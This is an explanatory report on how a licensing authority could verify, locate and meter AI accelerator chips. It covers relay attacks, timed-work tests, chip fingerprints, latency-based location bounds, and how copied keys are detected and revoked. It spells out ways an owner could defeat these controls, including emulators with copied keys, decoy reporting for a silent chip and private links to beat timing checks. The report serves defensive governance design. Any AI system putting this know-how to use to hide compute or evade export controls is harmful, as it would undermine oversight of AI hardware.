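A valid signature on a fresh nonce shows only that something with the key replied. The responder could be chip 4417 in its registered server, chip 4417 in another country, or a laptop with a copy of the chip's key. To tell these apart, the authority has to measure something else, such as how fast the responder computes, how its silicon behaves or how long its answer takes to arrive.

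### The cuckoo attack

In 2008, Parno, in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform*, described a relay that he named the cuckoo attack, after the bird that swaps its eggs for those of other birds. A user wants to know whether a computer is running safe software. The computer has a TPM, a small security chip that can sign a list of what is running. The attack has four steps:

1. The user's phone sends the computer a nonce.
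2. Malware on the computer forwards the nonce to a second computer, which belongs to the attacker.
3. The second computer has a genuine TPM and is running approved software, so its TPM signs a true statement.
4. The malware returns this statement to the phone.

The phone finds the certificate valid because the certificate shows only that the key belongs to some genuine TPM, not that the TPM is in this computer. The user then types a password into the infected computer.

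Parno wrote the user's assumptions in formal logic and found that they implied the same computer was both trusted and untrusted. The faulty assumption was that a TPM must be inside a computer if the computer's software reports that it is.

Unlike Parno's user, a licensing authority has a registry that lists the public key of chip 4417, so it can reject an answer from any other genuine chip. But a box with no accelerator in it can still forward the nonce to the real chip 4417. The owner needs no malware to do this because they already control the box.

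Disconnecting the network during an inspection is worth doing because the owner would then have to extract a key to cheat, instead of just forwarding messages. Parno shows that this isn't enough, because an attacker with physical possession of a TPM can extract its key and give it to the malware, which then answers without outside help.

Parno thought the most secure fix was a special port wired directly to the TPM, because software could not intercept messages sent through it. He recommended an easier fix, printing a hash of the TPM's public key on the computer's case. That works for a user who looks after a genuine machine, but an accelerator's owner could move the label to a dummy. A direct port would help an inspector more, but the inspector would also have to time the answers in case the port led to a hidden transmitter.

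### Binding an attestation to a session and a machine

A relay is easiest when the attestation is separate from the work that follows it. The usual repair is to tie the two together with a new key for each session:

1. The chip generates a temporary key pair.
2. It signs an attestation that contains both the customer's nonce and a hash of the temporary public key.
3. The customer and the chip use the temporary key to set up an encrypted connection, and the customer sends all data over it.

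A box that forwards the attestation doesn't have the temporary private key, so it can't read the data or do the work itself. It has to forward the data to the genuine chip, which then does the computation. This protects the customer, who mainly cares which chip handles the data, but it doesn't let an authority determine where that chip is.

The next step is to bind the chip to the server around it. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks a protected virtual machine on the server's processor together with up to eight Nvidia GPUs. The virtual machine and the GPU exchange keys to set up an encrypted channel. Intel recommends checking both because the processor's side establishes trust in the GPU and manages the data sent to it. Sending both the same nonce would not bind them together, because the owner could forward the nonce to a GPU in another building. The authority has to rely on protected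 software on the processor to confirm which GPU is at the other end of the channel.

That software is only as trustworthy as the processor's own attestation key. Chuang and colleagues used a key extracted from an Intel processor to pass off an Nvidia GPU attestation from a different computer as coming from their own.

### Fake GPUs on io.net

The company io.net runs a network that rents out GPUs belonging to many owners. In early 2024 it was promising rewards to people who connected their devices, and some made it appear that they had connected devices that did not exist.

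In an account of the attack published in late April, the chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, wrote that about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect in a spike ten days earlier, according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* gives the later counts. The network had recently reported more than half a million devices. The company verified 120,000 of them with tests, then found that people had cheated on those too. Its final figure was about 12,000 real, active GPUs, so as many as nine out of ten "verified" devices may have been fake.

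Company staff noticed the spike, and outsiders also helped expose the problem. According to Shadid's post, quoted by Chainspot, users reported that people were selling virtualized GPUs and other services for faking devices. The former drug company executive Martin Shkreli and others publicly questioned the company's numbers. Protos reports that someone used leaked user IDs to make fake devices appear on the network's public display. Most of the details come from Shadid, who had an interest in presenting the inflated count as an attack on the company rather than its own mistake.

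Before the attack, the company had sent heavy jobs to suspected fakes and banned those that failed to finish, according to IO Content Hub's *Token and Reward Related News*, a set of community notes. Coinlive reports that after the attack, Shadid announced a proof-of-work check for all devices and promised to publish the logs. Proof of work means solving a puzzle that takes a lot of computation but whose answer is easy to check.

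According to io.net's page *Proof of Work*, each device now has to solve a puzzle every hour and prove that it has as much video memory as its owner reported. This normally takes no more than 15 minutes, which is acceptable for a GPU waiting for a customer, but an accelerator in constant use could lose up to a quarter of its working time. One real GPU could also take the test for four devices if each test took 15 minutes and no two overlapped.

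Factory-certified keys would have stopped a fake GPU that existed only as a database entry, but not one with a key copied from a real chip. Computing tests are meant to catch fakes with copied keys.

### Work that has to finish in time

Parno mentions an early system called Pioneer, which checks an ordinary computer by having it run a calculation. Malware can't both imitate the calculation and hide itself without taking longer. The computer has to be offline during the test so that nothing else can help it. Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022), in *SAGE*, extended software-based attestation to Nvidia's A100. Their system needs no secret in the hardware, which they count as an advantage because attackers have extracted such secrets before.

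Monfared and colleagues applied the idea to AI governance in February 2026. They designed four tasks that depend on different strengths of a GPU and tested them on two Nvidia models, the small T4 and the H100.

#### Matrix multiplication

The authority sends a short random number. The chip expands it into two large matrices (tables of numbers) and multiplies them. The H100 experiments used matrices with 32,768 rows and columns, and multiplying two of them takes about 7 × 10^13 operations. At 10^15 operations a second, an H100 could finish in 0.07 seconds, while a laptop that manages 10^12 would need 70 seconds. Even a slow internet connection adds far less than 70 seconds.

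The authority doesn't have to repeat the multiplication to check it. Monfared and colleagues use a method that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. Suppose the chip has to multiply A and B:

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| B | 5, 6 | 7, 8 |
| Correct product | 19, 22 | 43, 50 |
| False product | 19, 22 | 43, 51 |

The authority picks a random column of 0s and 1s, say 0 over 1. Multiplying B by this column gives 6 and 8, and multiplying A by those gives 22 and 50. The correct product times the same column also gives 22 and 50, but the false one gives 22 and 51. The column 1 over 0 would have missed the error. A random column exposes any wrong answer at least half the time, so five columns miss it at most once in 32 tries and 20 columns at most once in a million.

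For the large matrices, five columns take about 1/2,200 as much work as the full multiplication. The main burden is moving the data, since the product is 4.3 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. The timing could end when the chip sends a hash of the product, and the chip could send the product itself later.

#### Hashing

The chip tries random inputs until it finds one whose hash is below a set value. Trial and error is the only way to find one, so the solving time depends on luck. In the T4 tests, solving times followed an exponential distribution, with many short times and a long tail.

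Suppose a real chip takes one second on average to solve a puzzle, an imitation takes ten, and the authority allows three. The real chip fails with probability e^−3, or 5 percent, and the imitation passes with probability 1 − e^−0.3, or 26 percent. One puzzle is therefore a poor test. If the authority instead sets 20 puzzles in a row and allows 60 seconds in total, the imitation passes only about once in 190,000 attempts, and a real chip almost never fails.

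#### Sequential steps

Here the chip squares a large number over and over, keeping only a remainder each time. Each step needs the result of the one before, so adding processors does not speed up the chain. Run times varied much less than with hashing. A GPU gets its speed from doing many things at once, so an ordinary processor may be just as fast at a single chain. Monfared and colleagues therefore ran many chains side by side, up to 256 on the T4.

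#### Memory

The authority fills most of the chip's memory with random data, then at an unpredictable moment asks for a hash that requires reading it. In the H100 experiment, which used 60 gigabytes of data, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the server's main memory instead of the GPU's. The delay was still easy to see in tests over a network.

This task used almost no extra power, because the chip had to answer only about once a minute on average. But the data has to stay in memory between checks, which leaves the customer only about 20 of an H100's 80 gigabytes, so an authority would probably save this test for inspections.

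### What timed work can't settle

The tests slowed down when a language model was running on the same GPU, and larger models slowed them more. Monfared and colleagues count this as a benefit because they want to detect use. But an authority that only wants to know whether the chip is real must either have the owner pause the chip's work during the test or allow extra time, which also makes it easier for an imitation to pass.

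The paper sets no formal pass marks and reports no rates of false alarms or missed cheats. It also rates the difficulty of handing the matrix task to another device inconsistently, as medium in a comparison of the four methods and as very high in the text. Medium seems more accurate, since anyone with another fast GPU can multiply matrices.

The main gap is that a second genuine GPU of the same model passes every one of these tests. Monfared and colleagues accept this and suggest using small rounding differences to recognize the GPU model, but those differences are the same in every chip of that model.

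A dishonest owner could therefore use one real H100 to do the timed work for many laptops that have copied keys. At 0.07 seconds per multiplication, one chip could answer more than 800 challenges a minute. The authority can make this much more expensive by challenging all of the owner's chips at once and giving each ten seconds of work. One H100 would then need about 1,000 seconds to answer for 100 chips, though it could still answer for one of them in ten seconds.

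### Recognizing a chip by its behavior

Ordinary software can measure a chip's fingerprint, a pattern of timing or behavior that differs between chips of the same model. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) proposed using fingerprints instead of keys, because an owner might extract the keys.

The test uses the small processors inside the chip, of which an H200, a close relative of the H100, has 132. In each of many rounds, the processors race to add one to a shared counter, and each records the number it finds there. The order in which they reach the counter depends partly on small physical differences between chips, and the numbers recorded over all the rounds form the fingerprint. The authority supplies a number, called a seed, that determines which part of each processor is used and how long it waits. Different seeds give different fingerprints, so an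 owner can't simply record one and replay it.

To compare two fingerprints, the authority adds up the differences between their entries:

| | Fingerprint | Distance from the new reading |
|---|---|---|
| New reading | 3, 2, 4, 1 | |
| Chip 4417, as registered | 3, 1, 4, 2 | 2 |
| Chip 4418, as registered | 1, 4, 2, 3 | 8 |

The new reading is not identical to either, but it is much closer to chip 4417's.

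Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s and ran the test ten times per chip with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. They treated eight of each set of ten runs as registered fingerprints and tried to identify the chip from the other two. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time. Taking the better match from a pair of runs identified the right chip every time (95 percent confidence interval, 98.5 to 100 percent).

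#### From 24 chips to a million

Even within that interval, the true error rate could be as high as 1.5 percent, or 15,000 wrong answers for every million chips an authority checked. The test also becomes harder as the number of chips grows, which is the bigger problem.

Suppose each wrong chip has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a closer match than the right one. With 24 chips, 23 are wrong, so identification would fail about once in 4,300 attempts. An experiment the size of Tee and Happel's would probably show no errors. With a million registered chips, about ten wrong ones would be closer on average, and the method would pick a wrong chip with probability 1 − e^−10, or 99.995 percent.

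A licensing authority usually only has to confirm a claimed identity, which is easier than finding a device among many because it takes one yes-or-no answer instead of a separate answer for each device. If the responder claims to be chip 4417, the authority compares the reading with that chip's registered fingerprint and accepts it if the distance is below a threshold. *CPU-Auth* (Swift, 2024) makes the same distinction for ordinary processors, which it tried to recognize by how their speed changed under load.

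If a random wrong chip has a 1 in 100,000 chance of falling below the threshold, that chance is the same whether the registry lists 24 chips or a million. But an owner with 1,000 spare chips could try them all and use the best match, raising the chance of success to about 1 percent. If 1 percent of legitimate chips failed a weekly check, aegistry of a million chips would produce 10,000 false alarms a week.

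Tee and Happel tested only the search for the closest match, so they give no error rates for a threshold. Their 24 chips form 276 pairs, far too few to measure a 1 in 100,000 chance. Swift collected over 50,000 recordings but had a similar shortage, because only 225 devices supplied the two or more that a comparison requires.

#### Other things to prove about fingerprints

Nobody knows yet whether an H200's fingerprint survives shipping, restarts, different temperatures and years of use, all of which Tee and Happel list as open questions. They refined the race by trial and error, without detailed knowledge of the chip's internal design, so it is hard to say how easily a program could learn to predict its results. Machine learning has defeated many PUFs that, like the race, respond to challenges. Tee and Happel suggest developing many different fingerprint tests, so that an owner who has learned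 to fake one doesn't know which will come next.

Registration would be slow. A weekly check for five years needs 260 unused seeds. If the factory ran each seed eight times, at 2.9 seconds a run, this would add about 1.7 hours to the production of every chip. The authority would then have to keep the results secret.

In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) measured how long each small processor in a GPU takes to read from each of several places in memory. During six hours of heavy load on an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU, the typical reading varied by only 0.09 clock cycles, which suggests that the timings are stable over short periods.

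They also reported 100 percent accuracy in telling the RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU with 188 small processors instead of 170 and a larger cache. Because these are different products, the result doesn't show that the method can distinguish two chips of the same product, which is what catching a clone requires. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge this and cite earlier research for that claim.

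Their measurements are better evidence for recognizing a GPU's model. An H200 showed two groups of 66 processors, with a delay of 31 cycles for reading across the divide. The newer B200 showed two groups of 74, and the old V100 showed no division. A customer could use these differences to catch a provider who charged for one model and supplied another.

The owner can also measure a stable map of delays, which is a drawback for an authority. An emulator could send back a recording unless each check required a new response, as it does with Tee and Happel's seeds.

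### How far away the responder can be

A fingerprint doesn't stop a relay, because the genuine chip produces the genuine fingerprint wherever it is. The remaining clue is the time the signal takes. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains how to turn this time into a distance. Light in optical fiber travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or 200 kilometers per millisecond. The signal has to go out and back, so:

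maximum distance = round-trip time × 200 ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Osaka sends chip 4417 a nonce and receives the signed answer 10 milliseconds later. The signal can have traveled at most 2,000 kilometers round trip, so the responder is within 1,000 kilometers of Osaka. Servers in other places each define a similar circle, and the responder must be where all the circles overlap.

IAPS applies the rule to network measurements. A signal between data centers in Tokyo and Osaka takes 4.665 milliseconds one way, which puts the responder within 933 kilometers and rules out China. A signal from Shanghai to Osaka takes 24.24 milliseconds, which puts the responder within 4,848 kilometers. A chip in Shanghai therefore could not pass as one in Tokyo, although the measurement alone would not prove that the chip was in China.

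#### Slow answers prove nothing

Owners can always delay an answer, and the internet often delays it too. IAPS notes that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about as long as one between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is roughly nine times farther away. A fast answer is therefore good evidence that the responder is near, but a slow one could come from any distance. The authority should set a time limit and treat any slower answer as a failed check that needs another test or an inspection.

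Having more servers nearby makes the location check much more precise. Alpay and Alpay first timed signals to 30 public servers. The tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometers, which ruled out nine of 11 false locations. They later timed signals to a B200 from 169 points around the world. After discarding one impossible reading, they placed the GPU within 44 kilometers of its stated data center and ruled out all 11 false locations. IAPS estimates that a few dozen servers would be enough to check that chips are outside restricted countries, for less than $1 million including setup and several years of operation.

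#### Ways to beat the clock

Some systems estimate distance from typical internet delays instead of the speed of light. An owner can fool them by renting a private fiber line, which avoids the usual detours and congestion. IAPS estimates that renting a line between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdańsk in Poland, about 100 kilometers apart, costs $7,800 to $117,000 a month. A fiber line can't get around a limit based on the speed of light in fiber, but a radio or laser link might, because signals travel about 50 percent faster through air. Using the faster speed in the formula prevents this but widens the 1,000-kilometer circle to 1,500. IAPS warns that many chips with honest owners, perhaps more than half, might then fail the check.

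Borders near cities remain a problem in any case, because a signal takes only one millisecond to travel 100 kilometers and back, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary network delays.

Attackers could also break into the servers that do the timing. IAPS cites research in which controlling a third of the servers moved the estimated location by about 700 kilometers.

If the chip does the timing, for example to lock itself when it is outside a permitted region, the servers must authenticate their replies. Otherwise, as Scott Best of the chip security company Rambus explains in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, an owner could set up false servers in a private data center that use the real servers' addresses.

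#### Time spent computing

The measured time also includes the time the chip takes to prepare its answer. The TPMs that Parno discussed took half a second or more to sign, long enough for light to circle the earth about four times. An authority could subtract the usual signing time, but subtracting nothing is safer because the owner may have found a faster way to sign. If the authority subtracts 4 milliseconds from a measured 10, it will conclude that the responder is within 600 kilometers. But if the owner can sign in 1 millisecond, the responder could be 900 kilometers away.

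Stefan Brands and David Chaum published a better solution in 1993, called distance bounding, which keeps the signature out of the timed part:

1. The chip picks 30 random bits and sends a hash that commits it to them.
2. The authority sends 30 random bits of its own, one at a time. The chip combines each with its own next bit using XOR and answers at once.
3. Afterwards, the chip reveals its bits and signs the whole exchange.

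A distant chip can't answer early without guessing the authority's next bit. It would guess all 30 correctly about once in a billion attempts.

Fingerprints make the problem worse. If a fingerprint takes 2.9 seconds and the owner finds a way to compute it 1 percent faster, that saves 29 milliseconds, enough time for a signal to travel 2,900 kilometers and back. Tee and Happel recognize the danger, writing that both the speed and the consistency of the fingerprint test matter. For now, it would be safer to identify the chip with the fingerprint and measure the distance with a separate, quick exchange. The two must then share a session, or the owner could have a different device answer each one.

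An inspector beside the server can detect relays much better than a distant one can. With a direct connection to the chip and an answering time known to within a microsecond, the inspector could detect a relay to any chip more than about 100 meters away.

A copied key defeats all of these limits, because a device near the Osaka server can use it to answer on time while chip 4417 is abroad.

### Which test catches which cheat

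The table assumes that the emulator and the clone both have a copied key, and that the clone is an accelerator of the same model as the original.

| Test | Emulator | Clone | Relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on a fresh nonce | No | No | No |
| Binding to the session and machine | No | No | Yes, if the server's processor is known and its key is still secret |
| Timed work | Yes, unless it borrows a suitable accelerator | No | No |
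| Chip fingerprint | Probably, unless software can predict the answers | Possibly, but nobody has shown this at scale | No |
| Signal delay | Only if it is too far away | Only if it is too far away | Yes, if the genuine chip is too far away |

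## Detecting, revoking and replacing copied keys

A clone on a real accelerator may pass every test the authority can run remotely, so some copied keys will go unnoticed at first. The damage depends on which key leaked, how soon the authority notices, and whether the genuine chips can get new keys.

### How many chips each leak affects

Suppose a manufacturer has a million accelerators in use, from ten facilities that each certified 100,000.

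| What leaks or fails | Identities affected | What the authority can save |
|---|---|---|
| One chip's reporting key | 1 | The chip itself, once new firmware gives it a new key |
| One chip's fused secret | 1 | Every other chip |
| A facility's certificate key | 100,000, or about 8,300 if the facility changes keys monthly | The genuine chips, if a list of their public keys predates the theft |
| The root key | 1 million | The genuine chips, on the same condition |
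| The signature method | Every chip that uses it, from any manufacturer | Reports already logged, and chips that also have a second method |

Stealing a facility's key or the root key doesn't reveal the private keys of genuine chips, so an authority with a complete registry can keep accepting those chips. Customers who rely on certificates alone have to wait for new certificates.

A break in the signature method is worse because it lets people compute private keys from public keys. A thief with a copy of the registry could then imitate every chip in it.

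### The HDCP master key

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) encrypts video on its way from a disc player or set-top box to a television. In September 2010, somebody posted its master key online, and Intel soon confirmed that it was genuine (Schneier, 2010, *Master HDCP Key Cracked*).

Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* explains that the central licensing body used the master key to compute every device's private key from its public key. In a small version, the master key has four numbers, with 3 and 5 in the first row and 5 and 2 in the second.

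| Device | Public key | Private key |
|---|---|---|
| Player | 1, 1 | 3 + 5 = 8, 5 + 2 = 7 |
| Television | 1, 2 | 3 + 10 = 13, 5 + 4 = 9 |

To agree on an encryption key, each device combines its own private key with the other's public key. The player gets 8 × 1 + 7 × 2 = 22, and the television gets 13 × 1 + 9 × 1 = 22.

Anyone who extracts both private keys can work out the master key. Subtracting the player's key from the television's gives 5 and 2, the master key's second row. Subtracting that row from the player's key gives 3 and 5, the first row. The real master key had 40 rows, so the keys from about 40 suitable devices would be enough to recover it. Scott Crosby and colleagues described this weakness in 2001.

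HDCP had a revocation list, but anyone with the master key could generate a new device key whenever one was blocked. Intel also could not change the keys in devices people already owned. TechSpot's *Intel leaked HDCP master key is real but its no big deal* reports that Intel expected several hundred licensed companies to keep using the system, and that it pointed to legal remedies against anyone selling devices that exploited the leak. Lawsuits may deter a television maker, but they would do little to stop a government that wanted unlicensed accelerators. A licensing scheme should therefore give every chip its own random secret, with no formula connecting one chip's secret to another's.

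### Two reports with the same number

Usage reports can expose a copied key if each one also includes a report number that goes up by one each time and the hash of the chip's previous report. The hashes link a chip's reports into a chain.

Suppose chip 4417 has sent report 52, which has a total of 40,362,880 units of work and the hash 7205. A thief then copies the chip's key and records into a second accelerator without the owner's knowledge. The original chip does 300,000 units a week. The copy starts a week later and does 500,000 a week.

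| Week | Report from the original | Report from the copy | What the registry shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No. 53, total 40,662,880, follows 7205 | None | One chain |
| 2 | No. 54, total 40,962,880, follows 3318 | No. 53, total 40,862,880, follows 7205 | Two different reports numbered 53 |
| 3 | No. 55, total 41,262,880, follows 9046 | No. 54, total 41,362,880, follows 6127 | Two chains that split after No. 52 |

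Both versions of report 53 have valid signatures, but a working chip never signs two different reports with the same number, so by the end of week 2 the authority knows that two devices have the key. It can't tell which is the original, so it has to send an inspector.

A more careful thief could intercept the original's report 53 and continue from there. The copy's report 54 would then conflict with the original's report 54. To avoid conflicts, the two devices would have to take turns and share every new record. Their combined work could still reveal the copying, since together they do 800,000 units a week and a single chip can do at most 604,800.

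The firmware must not cause false alarms. If chip 4417 signed report 53 and lost power before recording the number, it might later sign a different report 53. The firmware should therefore save each new number before releasing the report. At worst, a power loss then causes a skipped number, which is harmless.

This method needs signatures that identify the chip, so it wouldn't work with Intel's most private group signatures.

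### A decoy that reports for a silent chip

An owner who controls both devices can stop one of them from reporting. Suppose the owner disables chip 4417's meter and runs the chip at full speed, while an emulator with its key sends reports 53, 54 and 55, each adding 100,000 units. The registry receives one unbroken chain with a plausible total of 40,662,880. In those three weeks the chip did 1,814,400 units of work, and the reports omit 1,514,400 of them (about 1.5 × 10^21 operations).

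The emulator can answer every request for a report, so asking more often doesn't help. The authority needs evidence that doesn't depend on the key, such as the data center's electricity use or an unannounced inspection. An inspector who connected directly to chip 4417 might find that its records stopped at report 52. But the owner could have copied the emulator's records back into the chip, so the inspector should also check the electricity meter, and compare the chip's fingerprint if that proves reliable.

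### Leaked Android keys

Android phones have attestation keys that let an app's server, such as a bank's, check that it is dealing with a genuine, unmodified phone. For privacy, many phones share a key so that the key doesn't identify any one of them. Google's rules, as reproduced in Unplugged's *Keys and Credentials*, allow manufacturers to put the same key in 100,000 phones.

Some manufacturers let these keys leak. According to A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes*, this can happen when a manufacturer sells phones containing unencrypted key files meant only for testing. People copy the files and load the keys into other devices, which then pass as genuine. Revoking a leaked key makes those devices fail the check, but every genuine phone in the batch fails too.

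Heavy use exposes copied keys. A-SIT Plus cites community reports that keys sold on the black market often last from a few days to a couple of weeks once many people are using them. It is skeptical of some sellers' claims that their keys work for months or years. Licel's *The Device Passes Attestation. The Attacker Says Thanks* (2026) reports that Google revokes a misused key two months, on average, after Licel detects it. Licel sells this information, so it has a reason to emphasize the delay.

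The Android record suggests that an authority would quickly notice a key shared by hundreds of accelerators, but it gives much less reason to expect that the authority would catch a single decoy.

Google's policy shows how sharing keys can slow revocation. Android Developers' *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* states that Google typically revokes a leaked key within several days of discovery, but may take longer if the affected phones can securely receive new keys or if revocation would affect many phones. A leaked key shared by many phones may therefore stay usable for longer than one shared by few.

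### Revocation lists and online checks

A verifier can check for revoked certificates either by downloading a signed list of them or by querying a server about one certificate at a time, as the H100's verifier does.

*Trust but verify attestation with revocation* (Barnes and Willden, 2019) says Google tried both and found them too inflexible. Google replaced them with a single web address that returns a list of all revoked or suspended Android attestation keys, with a reason for each. Revocation is permanent and suspension is temporary. A verifier can save the list for a while and check many phones against it without a new request for each.

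An online revocation check is more current than a saved list of revoked keys, but whoever controls the network can block it. If the verifier accepts a chip when no answer arrives, an owner can defeat revocation by disconnecting from the network. The safe rule for a licensing authority is to issue no license until the check succeeds.

The authority can keep its own revocation list up to date, so it won't accept reports from revoked chips. Updating a chip in a data center with no outside connection is harder. If somebody steals a license-signing key, the chip needs a new revocation list to reject licenses signed with it, but the owner may not want it to have one. The owner can keep giving the chip an old list whose signature is still valid. Chainguard's *Principles for secure software distribution* describes this kind of attack, called a freeze attack, on software updates.

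The chip can guard against a stolen license-signing key by generating a nonce and rejecting new licenses until it receives a revocation list that contains the nonce. The owner can carry the nonce and the list by hand. A different key must sign the list, or the thief could sign a false one.

### The cost of stopping an honest owner's chip

Suppose owners have copied the keys of ten chips in a registry of a million, and the authority detects all ten. In the same year, faults make one in every 10,000 uncopied chips look cloned, which adds 100 false alarms. Of the 110 flagged chips, 100 are then uncopied.

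If the authority stopped every suspect chip for two weeks, an honest owner earning $2 an hour from one would lose $672. The real loss could be much larger, because one missing chip can hold up a computation that runs on thousands. Revoking a facility's certificate and stopping its 100,000 chips for two weeks would cost their owners at least $67 million.

The authority can reduce these losses by suspending a chip's normal license and issuing one-day licenses until an inspector arrives. A chip running at full speed can do 86,400 units of work under each one-day license. The authority should revoke the key permanently only if an inspection confirms that it was copied or the owner refuses an inspection.

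### Keys that last two months

Google has been replacing shared factory keys with a system called Remote Key Provisioning. Bires (2022), in *Upgrading Android Attestation*, describes how it works:

1. Each phone generates a permanent key pair. The factory reads out only the public key and sends it to Google.
2. When the phone goes online, it generates new attestation keys and signs a request for certificates with its permanent key.
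3. Google checks the request and returns certificates, which are generally valid for up to two months.
4. The phone repeats steps 2 and 3 when the certificates expire or it runs out of keys.

A leaked Android attestation key stops working within about two months, even if nobody notices the leak. Google can also refuse new certificates to phones running software with a known flaw until their owners update it. According to Android Developers, Google can revoke a single phone's key without affecting others.

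The change has been slow. Bires announced that Google would require the system in Android 13, but factory keys remained an option until Android 16. Older phones can't switch, so verifiers will have to accept factory keys for years.

An accelerator could use its permanent identity key to get a certificate for a new reporting key every month. An owner who extracted only December's reporting key could not use it in January. At $100,000 per extraction, supplying an emulator with a new reporting key every month for five years would cost $6 million. But an owner who extracted the identity key could request new certificates indefinitely, so the chip needs to protect that key better than the monthly ones.

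### How long vulnerable Intel machines stayed trusted

Software Guard Extensions (SGX) is Intel's older system for running code that a computer's owner can't read or change. *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, published on a website called SGX.Fail, examines what happened after researchers found flaws in it. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* gives these dates for a flaw that exposed signing keys:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
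| December 5, 2021 | Researchers tell Intel about the flaw |
| August 9, 2022 | The flaw becomes public |
| October 4, 2022 | Secret Network, a blockchain that relied on SGX for privacy, stops admitting new machines |
| November 29, 2022 | New date for Intel's checks to start rejecting unpatched machines |
| March 7, 2023 | Intel's original date for doing so |

An unpatched machine could therefore pass Intel's checks for 112 days after the flaw became public, rather than the 210 days originally planned. Intel delays rejecting unpatched machines to give computer makers time to distribute the fix, which took them almost two months across six major flaws.

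For 56 of those days, anyone with an inexpensive vulnerable computer could join Secret Network. Every machine on the network held the same master decryption key, and the researchers extracted it. Changing that key could protect future transactions but not past ones. Such a leak would do less harm to usage reports, which mainly need to be accurate rather than secret.

Some companies kept trusting unpatched machines. PowerDVD, a program for playing Blu-ray discs, accepted them because its maker couldn't expect customers to install the necessary updates. The researchers extracted attestation keys from an outdated computer and used them to obtain the secret keys that decrypt discs.

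A licensing authority that found a flaw in metering firmware would face the same choice, but it would have options between full trust and none. It could give chips with the old firmware one-day licenses for 60 days, then stop licensing them until their owners installed the update.

### Replacing a key after a leak

If a flaw in the metering firmware exposes the reporting key of a chip that uses DICE, a firmware update is enough to replace the key, unless the attacker has also learned the loader's secret or the fused secret.

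By contrast, a chip whose fused secret has leaked can't prove its identity remotely, because an emulator with the same secret can send any message that the chip could use as proof. Suppose the authority wants to send chip 4417 a new secret. It has to encrypt the message so that only chip 4417 can read it, but the emulator can compute the same decryption key. If the chip instead generates a new key and signs a request for a certificate, the emulator can sign an equally valid request for a key of its own.

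An inspector can identify the real chip by visiting it. In a Caliptra chip, the inspector could burn a random value that the emulator lacks into the fuses reserved for the owner, and the registry could then record the chip's new public key. This repair suits an honest owner whose chip's key someone else stole, for instance at the factory. An owner who copied the key could copy the new one too, so in that case the authority should retire the chip.

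Intel has specified a similar scheme for servers, in which the company that controls a machine signs a statement vouching for it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* explains that a factory reset gives the machine a new ID and invalidates old statements about it. Intel hadn't released the tools when the post appeared. A reset wouldn't prevent another TEE.fail attack. According to the post, every network that published a response to TEE.fail or WireTap either already controlled who could join or added such controls. A chip registry provides this control from the start.

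### Keeping old reports trustworthy

When the authority learns that someone has copied a chip's key, it should mark every report from that chip since its last successful inspection as doubtful, because the owner could have used the copied key for months before anyone noticed. *Aegon* (2026), a design for signed receipts from phones, keeps receipts valid if a verifier accepted them before the revocation, but that rule is too generous for metering.

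The verifier can at least protect earlier reports by adding each one to an append-only log on arrival. A thief who gets the key in June then can't replace the report from February.

Logging doesn't protect reports that arrive late, for example when an isolated data center hands over three months of them at once. For this, the chip can compute each month's key from the last and then erase the old one. Using a toy function that squares the key and keeps the last four digits, chip 4417's keys would be:

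- January: 8281
- February: 4961, from 8281² = 68,574,961
- March: 1521, from 4961² = 24,611,521

If a real hash replaced squaring, someone who got the March key could compute April's key but not February's, so they couldn't forge a February report.

The chip must erase the old keys completely. If January's key were derived from the fused secret, anyone who extracted that secret could recompute the whole series of keys. Keeping the keys encrypted in flash memory isn't enough, because the owner could save a copy each month and decrypt the copies after extracting the secret. The chip could instead write each new random key into unused fuses, then burn all of the old key's fuses to 1. With 256-bit keys, five years of monthly changes would take 15,360 fuses, so a designer would have to plan for this from the start.

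### When the signature method fails

Most deployed identity keys, including those in the H100, use elliptic curves, which a large enough quantum computer or a new mathematical method could break. Accelerators may stay in service for many years, so designers have to plan for such a break.

The risk became more pressing on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The companies didn't name the affected methods, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST, which include ML-DSA. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

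Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of national security systems to speed up the same move and to make it easy to switch methods again, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, as advising people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. His advice doesn't confirm that it was, but a licensing authority would be wise to follow it.

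#### Switching before the break

A chip can move to a new method remotely only while the old one is still secure. For chip 4417, the steps would be:

1. New firmware generates an ML-DSA key pair inside the chip.
2. The chip signs the new public key with its elliptic-curve identity key.
3. The authority checks this signature and adds the new public key to the registry.
4. From then on, every report needs both signatures. If elliptic curves fail, the authority ignores that signature and relies on ML-DSA.

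If the break came before step 3, anyone could forge the signature in step 2, so it would prove nothing. The authority would then have to send inspectors to a million chips. Caliptra chips that leave the factory with both kinds of key avoid this problem if the registry recorded both at the start.

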